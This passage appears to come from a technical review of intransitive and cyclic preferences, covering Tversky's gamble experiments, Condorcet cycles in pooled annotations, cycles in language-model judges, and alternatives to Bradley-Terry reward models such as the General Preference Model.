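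### Separating errors from real cycles

The mixture test looks only at how often a person chooses each option in each pair. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) shows that someone can pass this test even if their choices always form a cycle. Suppose a person compares A with B, B with C, and C with A once in each of 100 blocks of trials. In 66 blocks the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 the reverse. Every block contains a cycle, but the three probabilities are each 0.66 and sum to 1.98, which satisfies the triangle inequalities. Someone who switched between three consistent rankings, like the professor, would produce almost the same probabilities. Tversky's surviving records contain only the totals for each pair, so nobody can now tell whether his participants chose in cycles or switched between rankings.

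Regenwetter and colleagues use the totals for each pair because there are too many possible patterns of choices. Five gambles make ten pairs, which gives 1,024 possible patterns, and it would take 1,023 probabilities to describe how likely each one is. If every choice is independent of the others, ten probabilities are enough. They rely on the unrelated gambles between trials to make the choices independent. Birnbaum doubts that they are, since people who choose A over B may well be more likely to choose it again later in the session.

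He prefers a model in which a person has fixed preferences throughout a block and makes independent errors. The preferences may be transitive or cyclic, and they may change between blocks. To estimate the error rate, the researcher shows the same pair twice in a block. If a person errs with probability e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so reversals in 32% of blocks imply an error rate of 20%. The researcher can then calculate how many cycles errors alone would produce and compare this with the number observed.

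Birnbaum demonstrates the difference on invented data from 200 blocks, 71 of which show the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. The three probabilities around the loop, 0.795, 0.60 and 0.595, sum to 1.99, so the data are consistent with the mixture model. But the best transitive version of the error model fits the patterns badly, with a chi-squared statistic of 32.9 on one degree of freedom. The error model fits well if it assumes that the person truly has the cyclic preference in 66% of blocks and a consistent ranking in the rest, with an error rate of about 20%. The statistic is then 0.1 on three degrees of freedom.

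Birnbaum disagrees with Regenwetter and colleagues about the method but agrees that the evidence for intransitive preferences is weak. *Risky decision making* (2016) lists three attempts to replicate Tversky's experiment (two by Birnbaum and co-authors, and the Illinois study), none of which reproduced Tversky's pattern. Few participants chose as a lexicographic semiorder predicts. Birnbaum (2010) had already run three new tests of such rules, and few people's choices fitted any version of them.

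These failures are evidence against Tversky's mechanism, at least for gambles, more than against cycles in general. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* still cites Tversky, along with a 2018 paper by Butler and Pogrebna, as evidence of intransitive human judgments. Animals have violated the mixture model more clearly. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Waite's study of 12 birds, four violated the model significantly. None of the five people in Tsai and Böckenholt's study did, although each made a very large number of choices.

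Unreliable choices need not be cyclic. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the mixture model to people with damage to a part of the frontal lobe involved in judging value. They chose 15 times between each pair of five items, and their preferences were unstable but still transitive. An annotator who often gives a different answer to the same question may likewise be switching between consistent rankings.

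### Strong transitivity and the other options

According to *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, a review by Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) found limited evidence that people violate weak transitivity but plentiful evidence that they violate strong transitivity.

The prison inmates who compared rectangles for Tversky and Russo made choices that fit an order but violated strong transitivity. The larger rectangle ranked first and the other two tied, but the inmates chose one of the tied rectangles over the larger one more often than they chose the other. Strong transitivity requires tied options to do equally well against any other.

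In the probabilistic form of Tversky's additive difference model, an option's advantages on each attribute add up to a total, and the probability of choosing the option rises with that total. If options have three or more attributes and weak transitivity holds for all possible options, the advantages must be proportional to the differences between options, so strong transitivity holds too. People who violate only strong transitivity must therefore either follow another model or have cycles among options that nobody has tested. The model by He and Natenzon, in which some pairs are harder to compare than others, allows an order without strong transitivity.

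Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a different condition from transitivity, and testing it requires changing the set of options. Under Luce's axiom, adding an option should not change the odds between A and B. Two well-known effects violate this in opposite directions. In the similarity effect, adding a near-copy of A takes more choices from A than from B, as in the example of "cat" and "feline". In the attraction effect, adding a clearly worse version of A makes people choose A more often, presumably because A looks good beside it.

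Both effects involve lists of three, so neither shows that pairwise choices violate Bradley-Terry. But context can also affect choices between two options. *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* notes that the Bradley-Terry model requires the preference for a clementine over a grapefruit to be the same whether the other foods in the experiment are all citrus fruits or include cheesecake. This requirement can fail when options differ in several ways or when some resemble each other. Similarly, an annotator's p(A,B) might depend on which other responses they have read that day. A developer could test this by having the same pair judged in two batches that contain different other responses.

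### From gambles to written answers

Written answers can have the same structure as Tversky's gambles. Suppose a model produces five versions of an explanation, each slightly more readable and slightly less accurate than the one before. An annotator comparing any two adjacent versions may miss the small loss of accuracy and choose the more readable one, but prefer the first version when comparing it with the last. Accuracy corresponds to the discs, whose small differences were hard to see, and readability corresponds to the prizes, which were printed as numbers.

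There are also reasons to expect different results when annotators compare answers instead of gambles. A gamble has two attributes that are easy to see at a glance, while an answer has many, and annotators may not agree on what they are. Long answers have to be read one after the other. If Tversky was right about displays, this should encourage an overall impression of each answer and make cycles less likely, while a form that asks annotators to compare two answers on accuracy, then clarity, then tone should make cycles more likely. The gamble experiments can't settle this, since they didn't compare displays that encourage overall impressions with displays that encourage comparing one attribute at a time.

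*Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings* describes a study that is closer to comparing texts. Its 252 participants compared statements describing different motives and could also answer that two applied equally. Of 2,223 triads, 178 (8%) were intransitive, and about a third of the participants produced at least one. When participants ordered people's ages, heights and weights, which have a true order, 2.6% of the answers were intransitive. Some of the 8% must therefore be slips. The rest could come from cyclic preferences or from additional slips, since motives are harder to compare than heights and harder comparisons produce more slips. Repeating each comparison with the same person would help distinguish these explanations.

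Tversky didn't consider the lexicographic semiorder irrational. It saves effort and usually comes close to what a person wants, provided the options aren't designed to exploit it, as his gambles were. That condition is less safe to assume when a language model is trained on people's choices, because training favours whatever wins comparisons. If annotators overlook small losses of accuracy, a model could gain a little approval at each step and end up with answers that the same annotators would reject if they compared them with its original ones.

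## Cycles in pooled annotations and in language models' judgments

Annotators' pooled preferences can form a cycle, like those of Condorcet's three groups, even if each annotator ranks the responses consistently. Suppose equal numbers of parents, economists and accountants read three explanations of inflation. A tells a story, B gives a definition and C works through a calculation. Parents rank them A, B, C, economists B, C, A, and accountants C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, so the odds around the loop multiply to 8 instead of 1. More labels from the same groups would only measure the cycle more precisely.

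The cycle occurs only if the groups are fairly balanced. It disappears if any one group makes up half of the annotators, or if a quarter of all annotators share one ranking and the rest divide equally among the three groups. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses gave a cycle. The simulation treated every division as equally likely, so this figure isn't an estimate for real populations. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2001 paper by Kurrild-Klitgaard that describes a cycle in a large electorate.

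Pooling over prompts can produce a cycle, just as pooling over people can, even when all the voters agree. Suppose every voter on a leaderboard ranks three models A, B, C on coding prompts, B, C, A on mathematics and C, A, B on creative writing. If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two-thirds of the votes.

### Cycles in small panels

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In their setting, at least three labelers each rank all n responses to a prompt, independently of each other. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. The probability that the labelers' majority votes contain a cycle is then at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. With three labelers, the proof is short:

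1. Divide the responses into separate groups of three.
2. The three labelers can rank one group in 6³ = 216 ways. Twelve of these give a cycle, because there are two directions for the cycle and six ways to assign its three rankings to the labelers. The probability of a cycle in the group is therefore 1/18.
3. The groups have no responses in common, so their results are independent. The probability that none of them contains a cycle is 17/18 multiplied by itself once for each group.

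This means the probability of a cycle is at least 16% for 9 responses, 44% for 30, and 99.7% for 300. The true probabilities are higher because the proof ignores cycles among responses from different groups.

If all rankings are equally likely, the population is evenly split on every pair, which is a strange model of human preferences. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to populations that tend to rank some responses above others. In this model, each response has a strength. Each labeler picks a favourite with probability proportional to its strength, then picks the next from the remaining responses in the same way, until all are ranked. If the strengths stay within fixed limits, the probability of a cycle still approaches one exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on those limits and on the number of labelers.

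They conclude that a reward model will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences. But the cycles in their proofs are in the votes of the few labelers drawn for the panel, and the population those labelers come from has no cycles in this model. Liu and colleagues show that their procedure is equivalent to giving each response a random waiting time, with its strength as the rate, and ranking the responses from the shortest wait to the longest. The same process produces the Bradley-Terry formula. The Bradley-Terry assumption is therefore exactly true of the population, and a reward model with the right scores would describe it perfectly.

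Adding labelers makes cycles rarer when the responses differ in strength. If three responses have strengths 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three labelers produces a cycle about 2.5% of the time. With 101 labelers, this happens in fewer than one in a million panels. If the strengths are equal, the probability of a cycle instead rises from 5.6% with three labelers to about 9% with very many. In that case the population has no majority preference on any pair, so any cycle is due to chance.

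A cycle in the majority votes of three labelers is thus weak evidence against scoring, especially if someone found it by searching through many responses. New labels for the same responses from other members of the population can show whether the cycle exists in the population as a whole. A cycle like that of the parents, economists and accountants will persist, while one caused by a small panel will usually disappear. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that labelers in practice rank only a few responses, and the theorem guarantees little in that case.

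They prove a related result about the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other by a majority. In a panel of fixed size, the probability that one exists approaches zero as responses are added. With three labelers and n responses, it falls roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it. This holds even if a few labelers have arbitrary rankings, provided they are too few to affect the majority's independence. Simulations with a million runs per setting agreed with the predicted rate. This result, too, is about the panel, since the population has a Condorcet winner whenever one response is stronger than all the others.

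Some cycles don't matter for choosing the best response. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, but a fourth beats them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time. No set of scores agrees with all six majorities, but the fourth response has the highest average win rate, so a Bradley-Terry model fit to equally frequent comparisons still ranks it first.

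### What human preference data can show

Papers often state as a fact that human preferences are cyclic. Raheja and Pochhi, for example, write that cycles occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons. They support this by citing a training method designed for cyclic preferences, which shows how a developer might handle cycles but not how common they are.

Measuring how common they are requires closed triads, which are sets of three responses in which judges have compared every pair, and many labels for each pair. Datasets of human choices usually lack one or the other:

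| Source of comparisons | Design | What it can show about cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Typical reward dataset | One label per pair, each response in one pair | Nothing, because it has no closed triads |
| InstructGPT's labelers | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses | Nothing about one labeler, because a single ranking can't contain a cycle |
| Arena | About 100 votes per pair of models on average | Strong cycles among models, pooled over voters and prompts |
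| Jokes rated by crowdworkers | 5 labels per pair, each joke in 14 pairs | Little, because each majority is uncertain |

Agreement rates don't show how common cycles are in pooled annotations. In the cycle of parents, economists and accountants, two annotators picked at random agree on 56% of comparisons. InstructGPT's labelers agreed on 72.6%, but this is an average over many pairs, and the data could contain many cyclic triads or none.

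Arena's votes come closest to a direct test for cycles in pooled annotations. Makur and Singh found misfit in larger groups of models, but they tested only the product rule, which can fail without a cycle. The average of 100 votes per pair is enough to reliably detect a cycle with 65% majorities. A cycle with 55% majorities would need almost 1,000 votes per pair, and majorities tend to be narrow because Arena deliberately matches models that are close in strength. Some pairs have far more votes than average, so someone could test the triads among them directly. A cycle there might still come from the mixture of prompts or languages rather than from disagreement over the same answers.

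The jokes come from a dataset by Simpson, Do Dinh and colleagues, which Chawla and colleagues describe in detail. Crowdworkers compared 4,030 jokes in pairs and could also answer that neither was funnier. If the pairs were chosen at random, there should be about 370 closed triads. If all the jokes were equally funny, five coin tosses per pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of these triads, or about 90. Before treating the cycles in the data as evidence of cyclic taste, one would therefore need to compare their number with the number in a simulation where jokes have fixed scores and crowdworkers follow Bradley-Terry.

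Chawla and colleagues also used human votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't avoid hitting someone. They limited the data to scenarios with one person on each side, which left 60 kinds of person, such as a male executive crossing legally. They then kept the largest group in which a chain of wins leads from each kind to every other, which had 54 kinds. A single vote counts as a win in these chains, so if A beats B by 90 votes to 10, the 10 votes link B back to A. The chains ensure that a Bradley-Terry fit gives finite scores, but they can exist whether the majority preferences form an order or contain a cycle.

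### Labels written by language models

Many preference labels now come from language models instead of people. A cycle in these labels reflects the judge model and its instructions, and doesn't show that people reading the same answers would have cyclic preferences. It could come from a bias that most people don't share, such as a strong tendency to choose whichever answer comes first.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis, Rocktäschel and Kirk studied language models that judge other models' answers. As Chawla and colleagues summarise it, they found that the judges' preferences were not transitive and that the resulting rankings depended on the baseline, the model whose answers serve as the standard opponent. Many automatic evaluations compare each new model only with the baseline and rank the models by their win rates against it. This requires far fewer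 comparisons than testing every model against every other, but it produces no closed loops, so it can't show whether the judge's preferences are inconsistent.

Suppose a judge's preferences among models A, B, C and D are as follows:

| | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 70% | 55% |
| B wins | 60% | 65% |

A ranks above B when C is the baseline, but below B when D is. This can't happen under strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the higher of A and B to do at least as well as the other against every opponent. A ranking that changes with the baseline is therefore good evidence against Bradley-Terry and every other model that assumes strong transitivity. But the ranking can change without a majority cycle. If the judge also prefers A to B 52% of the time and C to D 60% of the time, all the majorities agree with the order A, B, C, D. Finding out whether the four can be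 put in one order would require the judge to compare A with B directly.

Two other papers that Chawla and colleagues cite, *LLM-RankFusion* (2024) and *ELSPR* (2025), also found cycles in language models' rankings. Both treat the cycles as a defect to repair in order to recover a stable ranking. Chawla and colleagues instead ask whether the cycles themselves have structure.

### Seven models and four sets of items

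Chawla and colleagues tested seven models that anyone can download, from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each model compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks:

- which of two jokes, from Simpson and colleagues' dataset, is funnier
- which of two people from the Moral Machine a car should sacrifice
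- which of two US cities has more inhabitants
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

The last two tasks have correct answers. For the cities, the researchers left a gap of at least 3,000 inhabitants between neighbours in the list, so that no pair was too close to judge. In each task, half of the instructions asked the model to play a role, such as a professional comedian. The models answered at their default sampling settings, and the researchers discarded any answer that didn't name one of the two options.

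They measured how far each model's choices fell short of strong transitivity and compared this with the shortfall that noise alone would produce. In the pooled answers, nearly every combination of model and task had significantly more violations than noise could explain. In one majority cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. They picked this triad out of 19,600 as an illustration, so it doesn't show how many other cycles there are, and the reported tests don't count them.

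To rule out effects of wording and position, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of four wordings and two presentation orders. The violations remained significant in every one. This is good evidence that they don't come from mixing wordings, but weaker evidence that they don't come from position, because separating the two orders can create violations. Within each order, the item listed earlier in the dataset always comes first, or always comes second. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have true scores of 0, 2 and 1, and coming first adds 1 to a score. If the earlier item always comes first, the model chooses item 2 over item 3 with probability 0.88, and item 3 over item 1 with probability 0.5. Strong transitivity then requires it to choose item 2 over item 1 with probability at least 0.88, but it does so with probability 0.73.

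The pooled test is less vulnerable to this kind of bias. If each pair appears equally often in both orders and the advantage of coming first is constant, the average probability still depends only on the score gap, so strong transitivity holds. A constant position bias therefore can't explain the violations in the pooled answers.

The letters that label the options are another possible cause. In the published procedure, each pair of items gets two random letters, which stay the same in every comparison of that pair. If a model tends to pick some letters over others, the result for each pair shifts in a random direction, which would look like intransitivity. Keeping the wording and order fixed doesn't remove these shifts. Chawla and colleagues note that the test could be repeated with fixed letters, but they concentrated on wording and order. Drawing new letters for every question would be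 a simple remedy.

### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that the violations arise because each model's answers combine several consistent orderings, as a divided population's answers do. Language models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many annotators. The researchers call this view a "parliament of thoughts". They claim only that the models behave as if they had several orderings, not that anything inside the network corresponds to those orderings.

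In their mixture model, each answer comes from one of up to five orderings, selected at random. Ordering k has weight w_k and its own scores r_k, and with probability α_k the answer is a random guess. The probability of choosing A over B is then

p(A,B) = Σ w_k · (α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(r_k(A) − r_k(B)))))

They summarise the weights by an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if five orderings share it equally. For each model and task, the table shows how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity, followed by the effective number of orderings. The shortfall is in percentage points per triad beyond what noise would produce, and is the median across the eight combinations of wording and order. An asterisk marks a fit that the researchers flagged as unreliable.

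| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2; 2.4 | 7.7; 1.0 | 5.8; 3.5* | 6.3; 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6; 1.9 | 4.1; 1.0 | 2.8; 1.0 | 2.4; 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8; 4.9 | 2.1; 4.1 | 2.4; 1.6* | 1.7; 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9; 2.8* | 5.5; 4.5 | 3.8; 1.9 | 3.0; 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6; 3.9 | 1.9; 2.0 | 1.2; 2.0 | 1.7; 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3; 1.0 | 3.1; 1.0 | 1.1; 3.1 | 1.1; 1.0 |
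| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6; 2.9 | not given; 3.0* | 1.7; 1.0 | 0.02; 1.1 |

For 9 of the 28 combinations, the fit needed only one ordering, or very nearly one. These include Gemma 4 31B on every task except jokes and Gemma 3 12B on every task except the Moral Machine. Yet all nine violated strong transitivity by more than noise would explain. OLMo's answers about half-lives needed only a single ordering but had the fifth-largest excess of violations in the table. A mixture of orderings can't explain the violations in these nine cases, unless the fitting method missed it.

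A single ordering can produce such violations if some pairs are harder to compare than others, as with the rectangles of different shapes. Chawla and colleagues argue that no single ordering could explain the violations, whatever curve turned score gaps into probabilities. Their argument is right if the same curve applies to every pair, but it doesn't cover cases where difficulty varies between pairs. They list two other explanations from earlier research, comparisons on several attributes and correlated noise, and acknowledge that their model can't distinguish correlated noise from several orderings.

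In the city task, the orderings can be compared with a right answer. Denver is the 19th largest US city. In DeepSeek-R1's answers, two orderings with a combined weight of 41% placed it third, almost level with New York, while the dominant ordering placed it 41st of the 50 cities. Qwen 2.5 was similarly inconsistent about Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and contrast it with the differences in values they see in the moral task.

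Confusion about one city doesn't have to create a cycle. In a simplified version, suppose the model always ranks the other cities correctly, but puts Denver above all of them in 41% of its answers and below all of them in the other 59%. Chicago then beats Louisville 100% of the time, and Louisville beats Denver 59% of the time. Strong transitivity requires Chicago to beat Denver 100% of the time, but it does so only 59% of the time. The majorities still form an order, with Denver wrongly at the bottom. It is unclear how many triads violate strong transitivity in DeepSeek-R1's real answers, since the paper gives an average of 5.7% in the main text and 42% in an appendix.

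To check whether the extra orderings only fitted noise, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this until every pair had been hidden once. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, whether or not the single model allowed for random guessing. Its advantage was small or absent for jokes and cities, and greatest for half-lives and the Moral Machine. In those last two tasks, one set of Bradley-Terry scores therefore misses something predictable. This may not be a set of several orderings, because they didn't test a model with one ordering and unequal difficulty.

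The estimated numbers of orderings are too uncertain to justify the decimals. In simulations with known orderings, the method recovered up to four orderings well, but it was less accurate with five and failed when most answers were guesses. Two of the estimates are 4.9, close to the limit of five that the researchers set.

A more basic difficulty is that the fit uses only how often each item beat each other item, and different mixtures can give the same totals. If half of a model's answers follow the ordering ABC and half follow CBA, every pair splits evenly, as it also does with BAC and CAB. For human annotators, Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone can't identify the different types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Chawla and colleagues' method can choose between mixtures only because it assumes that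 each ordering follows Bradley-Terry and has scores of a plausible size.

The triangle inequalities could sometimes rule out a mixture of consistent rankings. If a model chose A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.7 each, the probabilities would sum to 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2 for any such mixture. Repeatedly asking the model to rank all three items in one answer would also help, because the rankings would show which choices occur together.

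### People and models on the Moral Machine

Chawla and colleagues fitted the same mixture to the human votes on the Moral Machine and found three orderings of whom to spare. The largest, with 59% of the weight, ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The next, with 26%, ranks doctors, executives and others with high status who are obeying the law above children and pregnant women. The researchers don't interpret the third, which has the remaining 15%.

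This is evidence of systematic disagreement among people, but not of a cycle. If 59% of the choices always followed the first ordering, that ordering would win every majority. A cycle is possible only if choices from the first ordering are noisy enough for the other orderings to change some of the majorities. The weights are shares of comparisons, not people, so a voter who sometimes protects the vulnerable and sometimes the law-abiding could contribute to both orderings.

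Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering in this task. It resembled the largest human ordering, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), but was unrelated to the smallest. Gemma 3 12B, an earlier model from the same developer, had two orderings, and neither matched the largest or second-largest human ordering. The correlation between the two Gemma models' overall rankings was only 0.06. Chawla and colleagues take these results as a sign that the newer, larger model is better aligned with people. That may be true for the majority, but a model that always follows the largest ordering does not account for the 41% of human choices that come from the others.

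Comparing only overall rankings can also miss agreements and conflicts between models. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS had dissimilar rankings overall, but some of their separate orderings were similar. Other pairs of models agreed overall, but some of their orderings conflicted. These comparisons are uncertain because the method may not have found the right orderings.

### Are more capable models more coherent?

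*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted Thurstone's model to language models' choices and reported that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. This seems to contradict Chawla and colleagues, who found significant violations in every model they tested.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as coherent. A single set of scores can predict most of a model's choices even when those choices fail a sensitive test. In an extreme case, Qwen 3.6's answers about cities violated strong transitivity by 0.02 percentage points per triad more than noise would explain. This was statistically significant because there were so many comparisons, but it would hardly change any ranking. The same model's excess on the Moral Machine was 8.6 points, which is hard to dismiss as too small to matter.

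Chawla and colleagues' results also give some support to the claim about capability. OLMo, the smallest model, had the largest excess in all four tasks, and Gemma 4 had a smaller excess than Gemma 3 in every task. Qwen 3.6's excess was smaller than Qwen 2.5's for jokes and cities, but more than twice as large on the Moral Machine. Better knowledge of geography would make answers about cities more consistent, whereas a moral dilemma has no correct answer for a more capable model to learn. The seven models differ in developer, age and training method as well as size, so they can't establish a trend. The results also don't show how the largest models behave, because all seven run on one or two graphics processors.

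The two studies used different items, which could matter as much as the choice of models. A fair comparison would test models of several sizes from one family on the same items, with new letters for every question and both presentation orders. Half of the answers would be used to find the best single order and any majority cycles, and the other half to check them. If the confirmed cycles became rare in larger models while small violations of strong transitivity remained, both studies would be right, because one order would describe the models' majority choices but a Bradley-Terry model would still misstate some of the probabilities. If the cycles persisted in moral questions but not in factual ones, capability would be the wrong explanation for coherence, and a developer would need to check each kind of question separately.

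## Choosing a model when one order does not fit

The right alternative to Bradley-Terry depends on how the preferences depart from it. If the majorities form an order but the probabilities don't follow the logistic curve, the model can still give each response one score, and only the curve or the loss has to change. If each group of judges is consistent but the groups disagree, the model can give each group its own scores. A developer only needs a model that predicts the preference for each pair directly if cycles remain among the judges whose preferences matter.

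### Keeping one score per response

Sometimes adding one number is enough, such as the guessing rate Christiano and colleagues used to account for occasional random answers. When some pairs are harder to compare than others, He and Natenzon's model is an option because it keeps the scores and adds a difficulty for each pair. The sign estimator doesn't require choosing a curve that relates score differences to choice probabilities.

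Another option is the reward model from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, which gives each response a probability for every possible rating. Suppose half the annotators would rate A at 5 and half at 1, while everyone rates B at 3 and C at 2. Then A wins half its comparisons with B and half with C, but B always beats C. Bradley-Terry can't represent this, because it would have to give A and B equal scores, and therefore the same chance of beating C. To rank responses, the ordinal reward model still reduces each distribution to one score.

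This 32-billion-parameter model averaged 68.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 64.3% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because different teams trained the two models and one is larger.

### When groups disagree

Suppose annotators choose A over B half the time. Every annotator may be unsure, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or nobody may have a preference but the form requires a choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of anonymous yes-or-no labels can distinguish these cases. A lopsided split is also ambiguous. If A wins 70% of the votes, perhaps nobody was indifferent, or perhaps 40% preferred A and the other 60% chose at random.

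Asking the same annotators twice helps separate noise from lasting disagreement. With a 70-30 split, two annotators picked at random disagree 42% of the time. If annotators also contradict their own earlier answers 42% of the time, all the disagreement is noise, and if they never do, everyone has a fixed preference. The gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement, and a "no preference" option shows how many people are indifferent. This comparison assumes that annotators answer afresh each time. If they remember their first answer and repeat it, noise will look like lasting disagreement.

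Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. For each pair, they used 512 single labels, 2 to 64 repeated questions, and an equal number of labels that allowed abstention. Few preference datasets have that many labels for one pair, so a developer would probably have to measure lasting disagreement on a small sample.

The amount of lasting disagreement doesn't reveal the groups behind it. In the earlier example, an even split between the rankings ABC and CBA gave the same pairwise totals as an even split between BAC and CAB. Two labels from the same annotator can distinguish these populations, because people who choose A over B also choose B over C in the first population but C over B in the second. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that pairwise labels alone can make groups indistinguishable,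 whatever the analysis, and recommend richer, ternary feedback.

Methods for fitting groups usually alternate between estimating which group each annotator belongs to and fitting each group's scores using those estimates. Suppose two equally common groups choose A over B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. An annotator who chooses A belongs to the first group with probability 0.82, which rises to 0.99 after three such answers on similar pairs. A dataset is therefore much more useful if it records which labels came from the same person. Chidambaram and colleagues apply this approach to direct preference optimisation. Shirali and colleagues caution that the approach is complex and has no guarantee of finding the right groups.

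### Combining the groups' scores

A developer who has scores for each group can train a separate model for each one or combine the scores. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average gives a well-defined combined score. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores doesn't change its choices, but it can change which group has the lowest score for a response, and therefore which response a rule that protects the worst-off group would pick. With a weighted average, the added constant raises every response equally, so the ranking stays the same. But averaging treats score gaps as comparable between groups. A group that answers more consistently has larger gaps, and so more influence, even if its members don't care more about the outcome.

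Anonymous comparisons can't reveal the order of these averages. With two labels from each person, a developer can estimate V, the variance across users of the score gap between two responses, and use a better approximation:

p(A,B) ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V

Here m is the average gap, σ is the logistic function and σ″ is its second derivative. In the earlier example, 70% of people gain 1 from a new option and 30% lose 3, so the average change is −0.2 and V is 3.36. Applying the logistic function to this average gives the new option 45% of votes. The correction raises this to 49%, and the true figure is 53%.

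The correction wouldn't prevent the wrong choice here. Whenever V is below 4, the corrected probability is above one half exactly when m is positive. With a 53% vote for the new option, the formula would still imply that people gain from it on average.

If someone from each group labels every pair, an exact method is to keep only the pairs on which everyone agrees. The odds of everyone choosing A rather than everyone choosing B are the product of the individual odds, so the log odds are the sum of the individual gaps. If a panel of ten represents the example, with seven people gaining 1 and three losing 3, the sum is −2. Unanimous panels therefore favour the old option by more than seven to one, which is correct because the total loss exceeds the total gain. But only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, every consistent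 method that trains the language model directly on such panels must discard the pairs on which people disagree.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, a public set of chatbot comparisons, with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A reward model trained on anonymous labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average score. One trained on unanimous labels did so for 93.9%, but the researchers had to redraw the labels for each pair until all three groups agreed.

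### Reading two responses together

If the cycles are real, the most direct solution is the free pairwise classifier described earlier, which takes both responses as input and can represent any table of preferences. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of responses. A language model's prediction can also change when the two responses swap places, so it is often necessary to run each pair in both orders, which doubles the computation. Averaging the two predictions removes the inconsistency.

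There is little evidence that pairwise classifiers predict preferences better than Bradley-Terry models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reproduces results from the AI company DeepSeek for a pairwise classifier and a Bradley-Terry model, each with 27 billion parameters. The classifier averaged 69.0% on four benchmarks and the Bradley-Terry model 68.6%. Without RewardBench, which the paper describes as contaminated by training data, the classifier averaged 62.9% and the Bradley-Terry model 64.3%.

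### One vector per response

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a cheaper way to represent cycles, the General Preference Model. A network reads each response once and outputs a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a score. In the simplest version each vector has two numbers, and the log odds of A over B are

s(A,B) = a₁ · b₂ − a₂ · b₁

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so p(A,B) and p(B,A) always add up to 1. Let A be (1, 0), B be (−0.5, 0.87) and C be (−0.5, −0.87). Then

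- s(A,B) = 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- s(B,C) = (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- s(C,A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

Going anticlockwise, the vectors for responses A, B and C are a third of a turn apart. Each response beats any response whose vector is less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each wins with probability 0.70. Multiplying all the log odds by 0.47 would lower each of these probabilities to 0.6.

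Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every vector has the form (r(A), 1), because s(A,B) is then r(A) − r(B). With longer vectors, s(A,B) is the sum of the contributions from several pairs of numbers. If the number of responses is even, vectors of that length can reproduce any table of log odds. The network still processes each response only once, so 500 responses need 500 passes, and the multiplications that follow take almost no compute.

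Zhang and colleagues first tested the General Preference Model on artificial cycles. They used UltraFeedback, whose responses have ratings for several qualities, and arranged comparisons so that, for example, honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness and helpfulness beat honesty. On comparisons left out of training, the General Preference Model was right 100% of the time in all four datasets, while a Bradley-Terry model was right 50.0% to 62.9% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model could not exceed 66.7%, because it puts responses in one order, and an order gets at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. The test confirms that the General Preference Model can learn cycles when researchers build them into the data.

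Both kinds of model were then trained on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested on RewardBench. With a language model of 2 billion parameters, the best General Preference Model was 82.3% accurate, compared with 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. With 8 billion parameters, the figures were 91.9% and 90.6%.

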